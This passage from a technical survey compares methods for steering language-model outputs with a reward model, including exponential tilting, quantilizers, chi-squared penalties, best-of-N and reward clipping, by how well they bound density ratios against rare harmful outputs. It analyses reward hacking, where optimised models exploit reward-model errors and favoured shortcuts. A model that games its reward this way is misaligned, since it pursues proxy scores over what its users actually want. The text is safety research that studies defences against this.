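The best Rényi order is about 2.6 for the one-in-a-million event and 3.2 for the rarer one. The bound of 0.005 is close to 0.003, the actual probability of the worst such event under the tilt, so a better proof could lower it only a little. The quantilizer's bound is hundreds of times lower.

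The tilt and the quantilizer differ so much at the same KL divergence because rare events hardly affect KL divergence. Under this tilt, the top one-in-a-million outputs account for about 1% of the 2 nats but 23% of E_π0[w²], so the chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive to them. Every output a quantilizer can return has the same density ratio, so its Rényi divergence D_a is log(1/q) at every order a. For the tilt, D_a is 2a nats, which grows without limit from 2 nats at a = 1.

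Chi-squared divergence gives no fixed multiplier on the base distribution's expected harm. In Taylor's worst case, all the harm falls on a single output with base probability p and equals 1/p, so the base distribution's expected harm is always 1. The chi-squared limit on the tilt's expected harm is about 7.4/√p, which is 7,400 for a one-in-a-million output and 234,000 for a one-in-a-billion output. The quantilizer's limit is 7.4 in both cases.

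### What the tilt gains at equal KL divergence

However, no other distribution with the same KL divergence has a higher average reward than the tilt. Any that did would also score higher on the KL-penalised objective, which the tilt maximises.

When rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and both methods have a KL divergence of 1.30 nats, the tilt's average reward is 0.90 and the quantilizer's is 0.86. The tilt's largest density ratio is 10, compared with 3.7 for the quantilizer. When rewards are normally distributed and both divergences are 2 nats, the tilt raises the average reward by 2.0 standard deviations and the quantilizer raises it by 1.6.

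Each method is optimal under a different constraint. The table illustrates this by comparing how far each method moves from the base distribution when rewards are evenly spread and the average reward is held at 0.90. The middle row is for the distribution that maximises reward minus a chi-squared penalty.

| Method | Largest density ratio | E_π0[w²] | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | **5.0** | 5.0 | 1.61 |
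| Chi-squared penalty | 6.7 | **4.4** | 1.40 |
| Exponential tilt, β = 10 | 10.0 | 5.0 | **1.30** |

Each method has the lowest value in the column it optimises, so choosing a method requires deciding which column matters. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* notes that there is often no standard choice.

That paper also considers Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability has to move rather than on density ratios. This makes sense for images and other continuous data. In the paper's illustration, the base distribution has two peaks, at −2 and 2, and the reward is highest at 2. Penalising Wasserstein distance moves each output halfway towards 2, so the outputs near −2 end up near 0, in the gap between the peaks. The new density there is about 60 times the base density, while the largest ratio for the paper's KL version is 1.9. A small Wasserstein distance therefore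 limits expected harm if harm changes gradually as outputs move, but not if it is confined to outputs that the base distribution rarely produces.

### The case for a chi-squared penalty

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) argues for the chi-squared divergence. It applies the Cauchy–Schwarz bound to the reward model's absolute error, |r − r*|, where r* is the true reward. It assumes that both rewards lie between 0 and a known maximum, and that the mean squared error under the base distribution is ε². The expected absolute error under a new distribution is then at most ε · √(E_π0[w²]).

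Taylor assumed only a limit on the average error, and under that assumption, bounding expected harm requires a limit on the largest density ratio. If the mean squared error is known, a limit on the chi-squared divergence is enough. This stronger assumption mainly restricts large, rare mistakes. For example, an overestimate of 1,000 on a one-in-a-million output adds 0.001 to the average error but 1 to the mean squared error.

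Their method maximises expected reward minus b times half the chi-squared divergence, where b sets the strength of the penalty. The solution has density ratios

w(y) = max(r(y) − ℓ, 0) / b,

with the level ℓ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. The weight grows in a straight line with reward instead of exponentially, and outputs with rewards below ℓ get no probability. If the rewards have range R, the largest density ratio is at most 1 + R/b. A chi-squared penalty on a bounded reward therefore gives a density-ratio bound as well, one that grows only linearly with R/b. The corresponding limit for the tilt is exp(βR).

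The difference is large when one output is badly overrated. In the earlier example with evenly spread rewards and β = 5, a harmful one-in-a-million output with a reward of 4 had 94% of the probability under the tilt. A chi-squared penalty that gives the same average reward on the ordinary outputs would return it about twice in 100,000 draws. The chi-squared penalty also works for heavy-tailed rewards with finite variance, for which no tilt exists. The density ratio is then unbounded, because w keeps growing with reward.

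Huang and colleagues measure success by *regret*, which is how much less true reward a method earns than some good comparison policy. Let C be the comparison policy's value of E_π0[w²], which is low when the base distribution produces that policy's outputs fairly often. They prove that for any method there is a problem on which its regret is at least ¼ · ε · √C. Their chi-squared method matches this bound up to a constant factor if the developer sets b to about ε/√C. Best-of-N does not match it even with the ideal N, because on some problems its regret shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. Making the reward model's error a thousand times smaller would then reduce best-of-N's regret only a hundredfold.

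They also report an earlier result that the tilt can miss the best rate at every β, and they object that its density ratio is exponential, so exact sampling takes a lot of computation. They give exp(βR) as a lower bound on the tilt's density ratio, but it is an upper bound when rewards have range R. The computation needed is exponential for some reward distributions and modest for others, such as a uniform one.

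Huang and colleagues sample from their policy by drawing N outputs from the base model, using them to estimate ℓ, and accepting each output with probability proportional to w. They tested this on school mathematics (GSM8K), college mathematics and chemistry (parts of MMLU) and competition mathematics (MATH), using up to 8,192 draws per question. The table shows the results for Mistral AI's Mistral-7B with the smallest of four reward models, OASST, and the largest, ARMO. Each entry is the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model.

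| Test | OASST, chi-squared | OASST, best-of-N | ARMO, chi-squared | ARMO, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +4.2 | −12.1 | +53.2 | +63.7 |
| MMLU | +1.3 | −1.7 | +24.6 | +22.2 |
| MATH | +10.3 | −20.1 | +91.4 | +102.1 |

With the weaker reward model, best-of-N made Mistral-7B worse on all three tests, although the MMLU difference was well within its margin of error. With the better reward model, best-of-N came out ahead on GSM8K and MATH. The comparison also favoured the chi-squared method, because the researchers reported results for its best penalty strength but kept N at 8,192. They say that a well-tuned best-of-N performs about as well, which they attribute to the true reward being pass-or-fail. The ideal policy samples evenly from the correct answers, so its density ratios are all equal and its average ratio is also its largest. In that case, their theory predicts that tuned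 best-of-N is close to optimal.

### The case for best-of-N and a cut-off

A year later, one of the same researchers reached a different conclusion by changing the measure of success. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) use the *win rate*, the chance that a method's output beats a fresh output from the base model according to the true reward, with ties counting as half a win. They argue that because people usually train reward models by comparing pairs of outputs, the way a model ranks outputs may be more meaningful than the scores it gives them. They also measure the reward model's error with a pairwise error, ε_pw, which is roughly how often the model picks the wrong winner between two base outputs.

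On this measure, tuned best-of-N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The proof relies on best-of-N's density ratio never exceeding N, so best-of-N can multiply the effect of misranked pairs by at most N. The win rate can still fall if N is too large.

To prevent this, Sriraman and Block propose a penalty on the amount by which density ratios exceed a chosen limit M:

E_M(μ ‖ π0) = E_π0[ max(w − M, 0) ].

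This divergence has a direct meaning for rare events. The part of w up to M can raise an event's probability to at most M · p, and the excess can add at most E_M, so

P ≤ M · p + E_M.

For the normal tilt with a KL divergence of 2 nats, setting M = 1,820 bounds the probability of an event that is one in a million under the base distribution at 0.0018 + 0.0011. This sum, about 0.003, equals the probability of the worst such event under the tilt. Differential privacy uses guarantees of the same form, with a multiplier and a small allowance for exceeding it.

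Sriraman and Block prove that if the weight on this penalty equals the maximum reward, the best policy is a quantilizer. It samples from the top 1/M of the base distribution, ranked by reward, so its density ratio never exceeds M. They don't cite Taylor's paper, so they seem to have rediscovered the method while working on a different question.

The penalty's weight must be at least the gap between the highest reward and the cut-off. Otherwise, moving more probability to the top output adds more reward than penalty, and the limit M fails. If the reward is unbounded, no fixed weight is large enough. A developer can avoid this problem by applying the cut-off directly. The paper's practical version draws N outputs and returns one at random from the best N/M of them, rounded up. This version also keeps every density ratio at or below M, and drawing more samples does not weaken its guarantee.

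The trade-off looks much like Taylor's. Without ties, a quantilizer's win rate is 1 − q/2 if the ranking is right, and misranked pairs can reduce it by at most ε_pw/q. The guaranteed win rate is therefore

1 − q/2 − ε_pw/q.

If the reward model misjudges one pair in 200, q = 0.1 guarantees a win rate of 90%. With q = 0.01 the guarantee is only 49.5%, no better than using the original model unchanged.

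Sriraman and Block also show that on some problems the chi-squared method's regret in win rate exceeds the quantilizer's by an arbitrarily large factor, even when both are optimally tuned. They construct these problems for the proof and report no experiments, so the result does not show how often the difference matters.

The two papers prove different things under different assumptions, so they don't contradict each other. Win rate is a poor measure for limiting harm because a loss caused by a catastrophic output counts the same as one caused by a clumsy sentence. A policy that produces a catastrophe 1% of the time loses at most one percentage point of win rate for it. Huang and colleagues' lower bound depends on problems with large differences in reward on a few rare outputs, and Sriraman and Block say that best-of-N does well on win rate because such differences barely affect it. But the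 policy Sriraman and Block recommend has a density-ratio bound, which holds for every cost, regardless of the measure of success used to choose the policy.

Their results extend to win rates against a different model, as in benchmarks that compare outputs with those of GPT-4. The error terms then grow by a factor of L, the largest density ratio of that other model relative to the base model. For long texts, L could be extremely large. The paper has a footnote on Huang and colleagues' results that casts doubt on whether long outputs usually satisfy a limit on this kind of ratio.

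### Changing the penalty from prompt to prompt

Hsu and colleagues argue that neither penalty is best on every prompt. Their method, Best-of-Tails, uses a family of penalties with an order α between 1 and 2. At α = 1 the penalty is KL divergence and the method is the tilt. At α = 2 the penalty is chi-squared divergence. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an output's weight is

(1 + (α − 1) · β · r)^(1/(α − 1)).

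The method estimates κ, which is larger when more outputs score near the maximum, and sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the median estimate across prompts. When high rewards are rare, α is close to 1 and the method behaves like the tilt. When high rewards are common (a "heavy tail" in the paper's sense), α is close to 2. The paper's rationale is that finding rare good outputs requires a strong search, while having many high-scoring outputs creates more opportunities for reward hacking.

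The effective q supports the opposite conclusion. The table adds estimates of K for the other two methods to the earlier ones for the tilt, with β = 10, b = 0.1 and κ₀ = 0.1.

| κ | Effective q of the tilt | Largest ratio, tilt | Largest ratio, chi-squared penalty | Largest ratio, Best-of-Tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (high scores common) | 0.76 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 (even spread) | 0.10 | 10 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
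| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 5,100 | 10 | 16 |
| 0.01 (high scores very rare) | 0.00005 | 20,000 | 11 | 1,100 |

Changing the penalty achieves little when high scores are common. When high scores are rare, the tilt has almost no useful guarantee, and Best-of-Tails moves towards the tilt in this case. The factor by which the tilt can multiply the reward model's typical error, √(E_π0[w²]), follows the same pattern and is about 1.1 at κ = 10 and 3.0 at κ = 0.1.

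The paper's proof obscures this by approximating the tilt's exponential weight as linear when high rewards are rare. At κ = 0.1, the approximation gives a largest density ratio of 5.5 instead of 5,100. The paper's bound on regret depends on this ratio, K, through the term 2 · exp(−N/K), which accounts for having only N samples. With N = 1,024, the term is practically zero if K is 5.5, but about 1.6 if K is 5,100. Since true rewards in this scaling lie between 0 and 1, a bound of 1.6 is uninformative. The tilt may still work well on such prompts, but this part of the analysis doesn't support choosing it.

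The analysis also makes the chi-squared method look more conservative than it is. Hsu and colleagues use the weight 1 + βr without subtracting the level ℓ, so even the worst outputs keep some probability. For evenly spread rewards, the average reward under that weight cannot exceed 2/3, however weak the penalty, whereas under Huang and colleagues' version it approaches 1 as the penalty weakens.

The experiments favour Best-of-Tails more than the theory does. Hsu and colleagues used the same three academic tests with three base models and four reward models, and also AlpacaFarm, where a separate reward model stood in for human judgement. As they increased N from 1 to 1,024, Best-of-N and the tilt often improved and then declined, while the chi-squared method levelled off early. Best-of-Tails did better than all of them in some combinations, such as on MATH with Mistral-7B and a reward model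 based on Google's Gemma. In others it only matched the best of the fixed methods. These tests measure average quality, so they give little evidence about rare harms.

Best-of-Tails also cannot reliably detect a rare harm from its estimate of κ. The estimate uses only the top √N rewards. When N is 1,024, that is 32 rewards, which gives a standard error of about 18% even if the model of the tail is right. A one-in-a-million output that the reward model badly overrates would appear in only about one in a thousand samples of 1,024 outputs. In the rest, Best-of-Tails would choose the same α as if that output did not exist.

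## Restoring a density-ratio bound

The tilt has no useful bound when a few rare outputs have rewards far above the rest. A developer can restore one by changing the reward, by limiting the weight that any output can receive, or by returning one of a fixed number of samples from the base model. Each remedy gives up some of the reward's information about the best outputs. (Formulas and examples without a named source follow from the definitions.)

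### Putting a ceiling on the reward

A developer can clip the reward at a ceiling τ, so that every reward above τ counts as τ. If the lowest reward is r_min, the clipped rewards have a range of at most τ − r_min, and the range limit gives

K ≤ exp(β(τ − r_min)).

This bound grows quickly with β and gives no limit if rewards are unbounded below. A better bound uses the probability p that an output sampled from the base distribution has a reward at or above the ceiling τ. Clipping gives all such outputs the same top reward, so K ≤ 1/p for any β and r_min. Clipping at the 90th percentile of the base distribution's rewards therefore limits K to 10.

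The clipped tilt multiplies the probability of every output above the ceiling by the same factor. When rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, clipping at 0.9 with β = 10 lowers K from 10 to 5 and the average reward from 0.90 to 0.875. Weakening the tilt until K is 5 would lower the average reward to 0.81. Clipping lowers the average less because it leaves the relative probabilities of the other nine tenths of outputs unchanged.

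Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, make the reward level off gradually. They replace r with

log σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the reward of a reference output that is already good enough, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1. Well below the reference, the new reward rises almost in step with the old one. Above it, the new reward approaches a ceiling of 0.

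The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that people prefer the output to the reference. If an output counts as good when people prefer it, the tilt at β = 1 is the base distribution conditioned on the output being good. K is then at most one divided by the base distribution's chance of a good output. For other values of β,

K ≤ 1 / E_π0[ σ(r − r_ref)^β ].

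For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set the reference at the 85th percentile of the base model's rewards. About 15% of outputs then have a σ of at least one half, so K is at most about 2^β/0.15. This bound is about 13 at β = 1 and 6,800 at β = 10.

The experiments used a small version of Google's PaLM 2, trained to be helpful or harmless with many strengths of KL penalty. At every KL divergence, the transformed reward gave a higher win rate than the raw one, according to two separate judges. The models also made less use of shortcuts that the reward model favoured, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to consult a professional. Both parts of the formula were necessary. Subtracting the reference reward alone doesn't change the tilt, and using the log-sigmoid with the same reference value for every prompt made the results worse.

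*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the sigmoid itself as the reward, averaged over several reference outputs. This reward lies between 0 and 1, so K ≤ exp(β). The purpose was to stabilise training, and the KL penalty had a weight of 0.005, so β = 200 and the bound on K is about 10⁸⁷. Keeping the bound below 100 would take a penalty weight of at least 0.22.

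In their main comparison, they trained Google's Gemma2-2B with each method for one pass over the data. The table gives the length-corrected percentage of answers that a judge preferred to those of the model before reinforcement learning.

| Reward used in training | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0.0 |
| Log-sigmoid, reference at the 85th percentile | 47.6 |
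| Rescaled using the lowest and highest rewards seen | 67.0 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8 |

Fu and colleagues' clipping used a ceiling based on the running mean and standard deviation of the rewards, so the ceiling could rise as training raised the rewards. Its failure is therefore not evidence against a fixed ceiling. When they tried fixed ceilings in another experiment, a lower ceiling reduced reward hacking. But the moving ceiling can't fully explain why clipping failed, because rescaling by the lowest and highest rewards also used running values and did well. The log-sigmoid's poor result is hard to compare with Wang and colleagues' experiments, which covered many penalty strengths.

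Among the other base models, the sigmoid prevented a collapse in Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B but made little difference to Qwen3-4B. According to the paper, it had a limited effect on the best checkpoint's win rate. Its main benefit was to keep the model good for longer, which makes it easier to stop training before quality drops.

None of these experiments measured density ratios. A bound on K also applies only to the tilt that training aims for. A trained network approximates that tilt on outputs like those it saw during training, but may differ from it on rare ones.

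### Replacing rewards with ranks

The protection from a sigmoid depends on the units of the reward, because the curve levels off only for rewards several units above or below the reference. Ranks have no units. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, replace each reward with its quantile, the share of base outputs whose reward is no higher:

r_quantile(y) = P_π0( r(Y) ≤ r(y) ).

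If ties are negligible, quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, so K is β/(1 − exp(−β)), or about β. A developer who wants K to be about 10 can therefore use β = 10 for every prompt.

The next table uses the earlier example, in which ordinary rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and one harmful output has a base probability of one in a million and a reward of 4. Each row uses the β that makes the tilt favour the best ordinary output over the worst by the same factor, about 148.

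| Reward given to the tilt | Harmful outputs per million |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 940,000 |
| Sigmoid, centred at 0.5 | 6,000 |
| Log-sigmoid, centred at 0.85 | 620 |
| Clipped at 1 | 5 |
| Quantile | 5 |

If all the rewards were ten times larger, sampling with the sigmoid would produce the harmful output only about three times in a million, because the sigmoid would already have levelled off at the rewards of ordinary outputs.

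Matrenok and colleagues wanted quantiles for a different reason. Their method fits a model's log density ratios directly to the rewards, which requires log Z for every prompt. They calculate that with normally distributed rewards and β = 10, a usable estimate of Z would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. Using quantiles avoids the need for an estimate because Z then has an exact formula.

The experiments covered four methods, with 225 models trained per method, all on stored data. For Llama 8B, quantile training gave the highest length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval, at 50.6% and 49.8% on the two training datasets, against 49.2% and 47.0% for the best alternative. For Mistral 7B, it did about as well as the best alternative. On LeetCode programming problems, quantile training raised the average share of tests passed from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for the next-best method.

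Replacing rewards with their quantiles discards the size of the differences between them. Suppose 1% of programs pass a test. Failures have a quantile of 0.99 and passes a quantile of 1, so tilting by quantile at β = 10 raises the pass rate only to 1.1%. Tilting by the original rewards, 0 for a failure and 1 for a pass, would raise it above 99% at the same β. Matrenok and colleagues treat the reward as continuous in their main method and derive a separate version for rewards with few possible values.

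The developer also has to estimate the quantiles. For their chat models, Matrenok and colleagues needed one reference output per prompt on one dataset and three on the other. With a single reference, the estimated quantile is either 0 or 1, so the exact tilt towards that estimate is the pass-or-fail tilt. If the reference happens to be in the top 1% of outputs, K is at least about 100 at β = 10, instead of 10. K exceeds 10 on about one prompt in ten. Good average results with one reference therefore don't show that one is enough for the bound.

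### Limiting the weights directly

Instead of choosing a new reward, the developer can keep the KL-regularised objective and add the quantilizer's limit as a constraint:

maximise E_μ[r] − (1/β) · KL(μ ‖ π0), subject to μ(y) ≤ π0(y)/q for every y.

The following solution is a direct calculation, not a result taken from a paper. In terms of the density ratio w, the objective is the base distribution's average of w·r − (1/β)·w·log w. The ratios must also average 1. Subtracting λw from each term, for some number λ, takes the same total λ from every permitted distribution, so it does not affect which one is best. What remains is

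w·r − (1/β)·w·log w − λw,

which we can maximise separately for each output. As w increases, this expression rises to a single peak and then falls. Setting its derivative to zero puts the peak at w = exp(βr − ν), where ν = 1 + βλ. If the peak is above the limit of 1/q, the best permitted choice is the limit itself. Hence the optimum is

μ(y) = π0(y) · min( exp(β r(y) − ν), 1/q ),

with ν chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. For q below 1, such a ν exists for any rewards, including heavy-tailed ones for which no ordinary tilt exists.

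As q approaches 0, the bound 1/q on the density ratio grows without limit and ν approaches log Z, which gives the ordinary tilt if Z is finite. As β grows with q fixed, the ratio stays at 1/q for outputs above a cut-off and falls to zero for those below it, which gives the q-quantilizer.

On the toy list, a limit of 10 gives the following results.

| β | Average reward | KL divergence | Largest ratio | Largest ratio without the limit |
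|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.61 | 0.16 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 2.24 | 0.62 | 10 | 10.8 |
| 2 | 2.80 | 1.42 | 10 | 37.4 |
| 5 | 3.09 | 2.22 | 10 | 94.2 |
| No KL penalty (0.1-quantilizer) | 3.10 | 2.30 | 10 | 100 |

At β = 2, the weight-limited tilt scores 2.09 on the KL-regularised objective, compared with 2.19 for the unrestricted tilt and 1.95 for the quantilizer. The limit lowers the tilt's score by 0.10 and reduces its worst-case multiplier from 37 to 10.

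The weight-limited tilt is also the tilt towards a clipped reward. An output reaches the limit when its reward is at least τ = (ν + log(1/q))/β, and clipping the rewards at τ gives exactly the same distribution. Clipping is therefore the best way to impose a density-ratio limit on the KL-regularised objective, provided that the developer chooses the right ceiling. If the limit matters at all, that ceiling is the solution of

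E_π0[ exp(−β · max(τ − r, 0)) ] = q.

Each term in this average lies between 0 and 1, so a developer can estimate τ from samples without knowing the highest reward. On the toy list at β = 1, a sample that missed output E gave an estimate of K that was far too low. With a limit of 10, the same sample gives τ = 3.82. When E appears, its reward counts as 3.82 whether it was 4 or 8, so the true K is 9.2, which is within the limit.

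### Returning one of N samples

A limited number of samples gives a bound without any knowledge of the rewards. Suppose a system draws N outputs independently from the base distribution and returns one of them. It can return y only if y is among the draws. Each draw is y with probability π0(y), so the chance that at least one of them is y is at most N times that. Therefore

μ(y) ≤ N · π0(y).

The proof does not depend on the rule for choosing among the N outputs, so the bound holds even if rewards are unbounded, the reward model is badly wrong, or an adversary makes the choice. Any such sampler has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 1/N.

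Best-of-N comes close to this limit. According to *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024), its density ratio is N · F^(N−1), where F is the output's quantile and ties are negligible. The ratio reaches its maximum of N at the top quantile. Best-of-N is also the exponential tilt for the reward log F with β = N − 1, so it is another tilt whose transformed reward has a ceiling. For evenly spread rewards, best-of-10 averages 0.91, compared with 0.95 for the 0.1-quantilizer and 0.90 for the tilt with K = 10.

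*Soft best-of-N* draws N outputs and chooses among them with probability proportional to exp(β r). At β = 0, it returns a random draw, and as β grows it becomes best-of-N. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives its exact distribution, whose density ratio is

w(y) = E[ N · exp(β r(y)) / ( exp(β r(y)) + Σ exp(β r(Y_i)) ) ],

where the sum runs over the other N − 1 draws. If rewards have range R, each term of the sum is at least exp(−βR) times exp(β r(y)). The ratio is therefore at most

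N / ( 1 + (N − 1) · exp(−βR) ).

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* proves that the logarithm of this expression bounds the KL divergence. The expression itself also bounds every density ratio. It never exceeds either N or the tilt's range-based bound of exp(βR). With N = 10 and βR = 2, for example, it is 4.5, while exp(βR) is 7.4.

A model trained to imitate best-of-N lacks this guarantee. Khalaf and colleagues list several methods for training such models, which avoid drawing N samples for each answer. The trained model generates outputs directly instead of choosing among base samples, so N no longer limits how much more likely an output can be than under the base model.

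### The price of a closer approximation

As N grows, soft best-of-N approaches the tilt. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL divergence from the tilt to the sampler is at most log(1 + χ²/N), where χ² is the tilt's chi-squared divergence from the base distribution, and that the 1/N rate cannot be improved in general. For rewards between 0 and 1, the sampler's average reward falls short of the tilt's by a fraction of at most

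(K − 1) / (K − 1 + N).

If K = 10, this limit is 47% at N = 10 and 8% at N = 100. Guaranteeing an average reward close to the tilt's therefore requires an N well above K, which makes the sample limit weaker than the tilt's own bound.

When K is huge, the sample limit protects against harm by preventing the sampler from closely approximating the tilted distribution. The next table shows soft best-of-N at β = 5 with the same harmful one-in-a-million output as before.

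| N | Limit on the harmful output's probability | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 | 0.94 |

With ten million draws, the sampler nearly reproduces the tilt, including its failure. Sriraman and Block's sampler avoids this problem because it approaches a quantilizer as N grows.

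The same trade-off applies to a system that decides when to stop based only on what it has already drawn. The average number of times such a system draws y is π0(y) times its average number of draws. It cannot return y more often than it draws y, so no density ratio can exceed the average number of draws. Best-of-Poisson makes μ + 1 draws on average, so its limit is μ + 1, which equals the largest ratio in Khalaf and colleagues' formula. By the same bound, a system that reproduces the tilt exactly by returning one of its base samples must make at least K draws on average.

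*Rejection sampling*, the earlier method of keeping each draw with probability exp(−β × shortfall), reaches that minimum. This probability equals w(y)/K, and density ratios average 1 under the base distribution, so the method keeps one draw in K on average. In the example above, one exact sample from the tilt takes about 940,000 draws. If the tilt's ratios have no upper limit, as with normally distributed rewards, no exact method of this kind has a finite average number of draws.

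A developer who does not know the highest reward may guess a value τ for it. The sampler then accepts an output of reward r with probability exp(β(r − τ)), or always if r is above τ. If τ is too low, the accepted outputs follow the clipped tilt, which is the weight-limited tilt with 1/q equal to the average number of draws. Underestimating the highest reward therefore makes the sampler safer than the exact tilt and reduces the number of draws it needs.

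### Resampling partial texts

Sequential Monte Carlo needs far fewer complete samples than rejection sampling because it discards unpromising texts early. Suppose it keeps N partial texts, extends each one with the base model, and then resamples by drawing N of them with replacement, favouring those with high weights. After the last resampling step, it returns one of the N texts at random.

We can bound its density ratio by counting copies of the beginning of some text y. After the first extension, the average number of copies is N times the base probability of that beginning. Resampling can fill the whole population with copies if at least one exists, so it multiplies the average number by at most N. The next extension multiplies the average by the base model's probability of the right continuation. These probabilities combine into π0(y). After S resampling steps, the population contains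 at most N · N^S · π0(y) copies of the finished text on average, and picking one of N texts at random divides this by N. Hence

μ(y) ≤ N^S · π0(y).

With S = 1, the sampler is soft best-of-N and the bound is N again. With 100 partial texts and ten resampling steps, the bound is 10²⁰. The bound grows for the same reason as in Taylor's example of repeated trades, where a safe limit on each decision permits a huge change in the whole sequence.

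The bound can be very loose. If a continuation already has a probability of one half, no step can make it more than twice as likely. For a 200-token text in which every token has that probability, resampling 100 texts after every token gives a bound of 10⁴⁰⁰, although the ratio cannot exceed about 10⁶⁰. Similar weights can also keep the ratio below the bound, because a step whose largest weight is at most W times its smallest multiplies the average number of copies by at most W. The bound is tightest when each part of a text is very rare and has an extreme weight. A text that exploited errors in the reward model at every stage would also have these properties, so a developer who relies on the sample limit should seldom resample.

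### What softening achieves in experiments

Choosing less greedily among N samples can improve average quality when the reward model is unreliable. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* reports an experiment in which the language model Olmo-2 1B answered prompts from the Attaq dataset and a separate model judged the answers. With a weak reward model, best-of-N got worse as N became large, and soft best-of-N reduced the decline.

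The paper also proves that soft best-of-N can have a smaller upper bound on regret than best-of-N when the reward is wrong. Both bounds contain the square root of 1/p, where p is the base probability of the top-scoring outputs. For the earlier 200-token text, that square root would be about 10³⁰, so neither bound is very informative for long outputs. A smaller upper bound also doesn't imply that the actual regret is smaller.

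Khalaf and colleagues ask how strongly to select. They prove that under common conditions, as selection gets stronger, the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. If it rises and then falls, the peak is the *hacking threshold*. For soft best-of-N, the average stops rising when the reward model's scores are no longer correlated with true reward among the outputs that soft best-of-N returns. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds that point using outputs that have both a reward model score and a true reward score.

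To test it, they generated 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt and reversed the relationship between the two rewards among the highest-scoring responses. When the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-N with a tuned β achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N once N reached about 50. In a second test, they trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. When best-of-N peaked and then declined, soft best-of-N with a tuned β stayed at the peak. When the small reward model disagreed with the larger one throughout, the best choice was β = 0.

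HedgeTune needs true scores for a calibration sample, and it maximises average true reward. A one-in-a-million harm would usually be missing from that sample, so the tuned β gives no protection against it. The limit of N applies whether or not the sample contains the harm.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (September 2026) compared best-of-N with exponential tilting on a larger scale in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward, and trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its preferences. They then scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each amount of preference data, they recorded the highest average true reward that each method reached at any selection strength.

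This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, in almost the same way for both methods. For the smallest reward model and noiseless preferences, this square-root formula explained 99.2% of the variation for best-of-N and 99.1% for the tilt. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well, at 99.0% and 98.8%, so that model's results can't be used to choose between the two formulas.

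Under their theory, the KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Best-of-N has a KL divergence of about log N − 1, so N would grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The worst-case multiplier on harm grows with N, even though the average true reward rises very slowly.

The close agreement between the methods is weak evidence about the tilt's worst case. Aouad and colleagues computed the tilt within each pool of 8,192 responses, which makes it soft best-of-N with N = 8,192. Both methods could therefore multiply any output's probability by at most 8,192, whatever β was. The pools for all 128 prompts held about a million responses in total, so a kind of output that the base model produces once in a million times would have appeared about once in the whole study.
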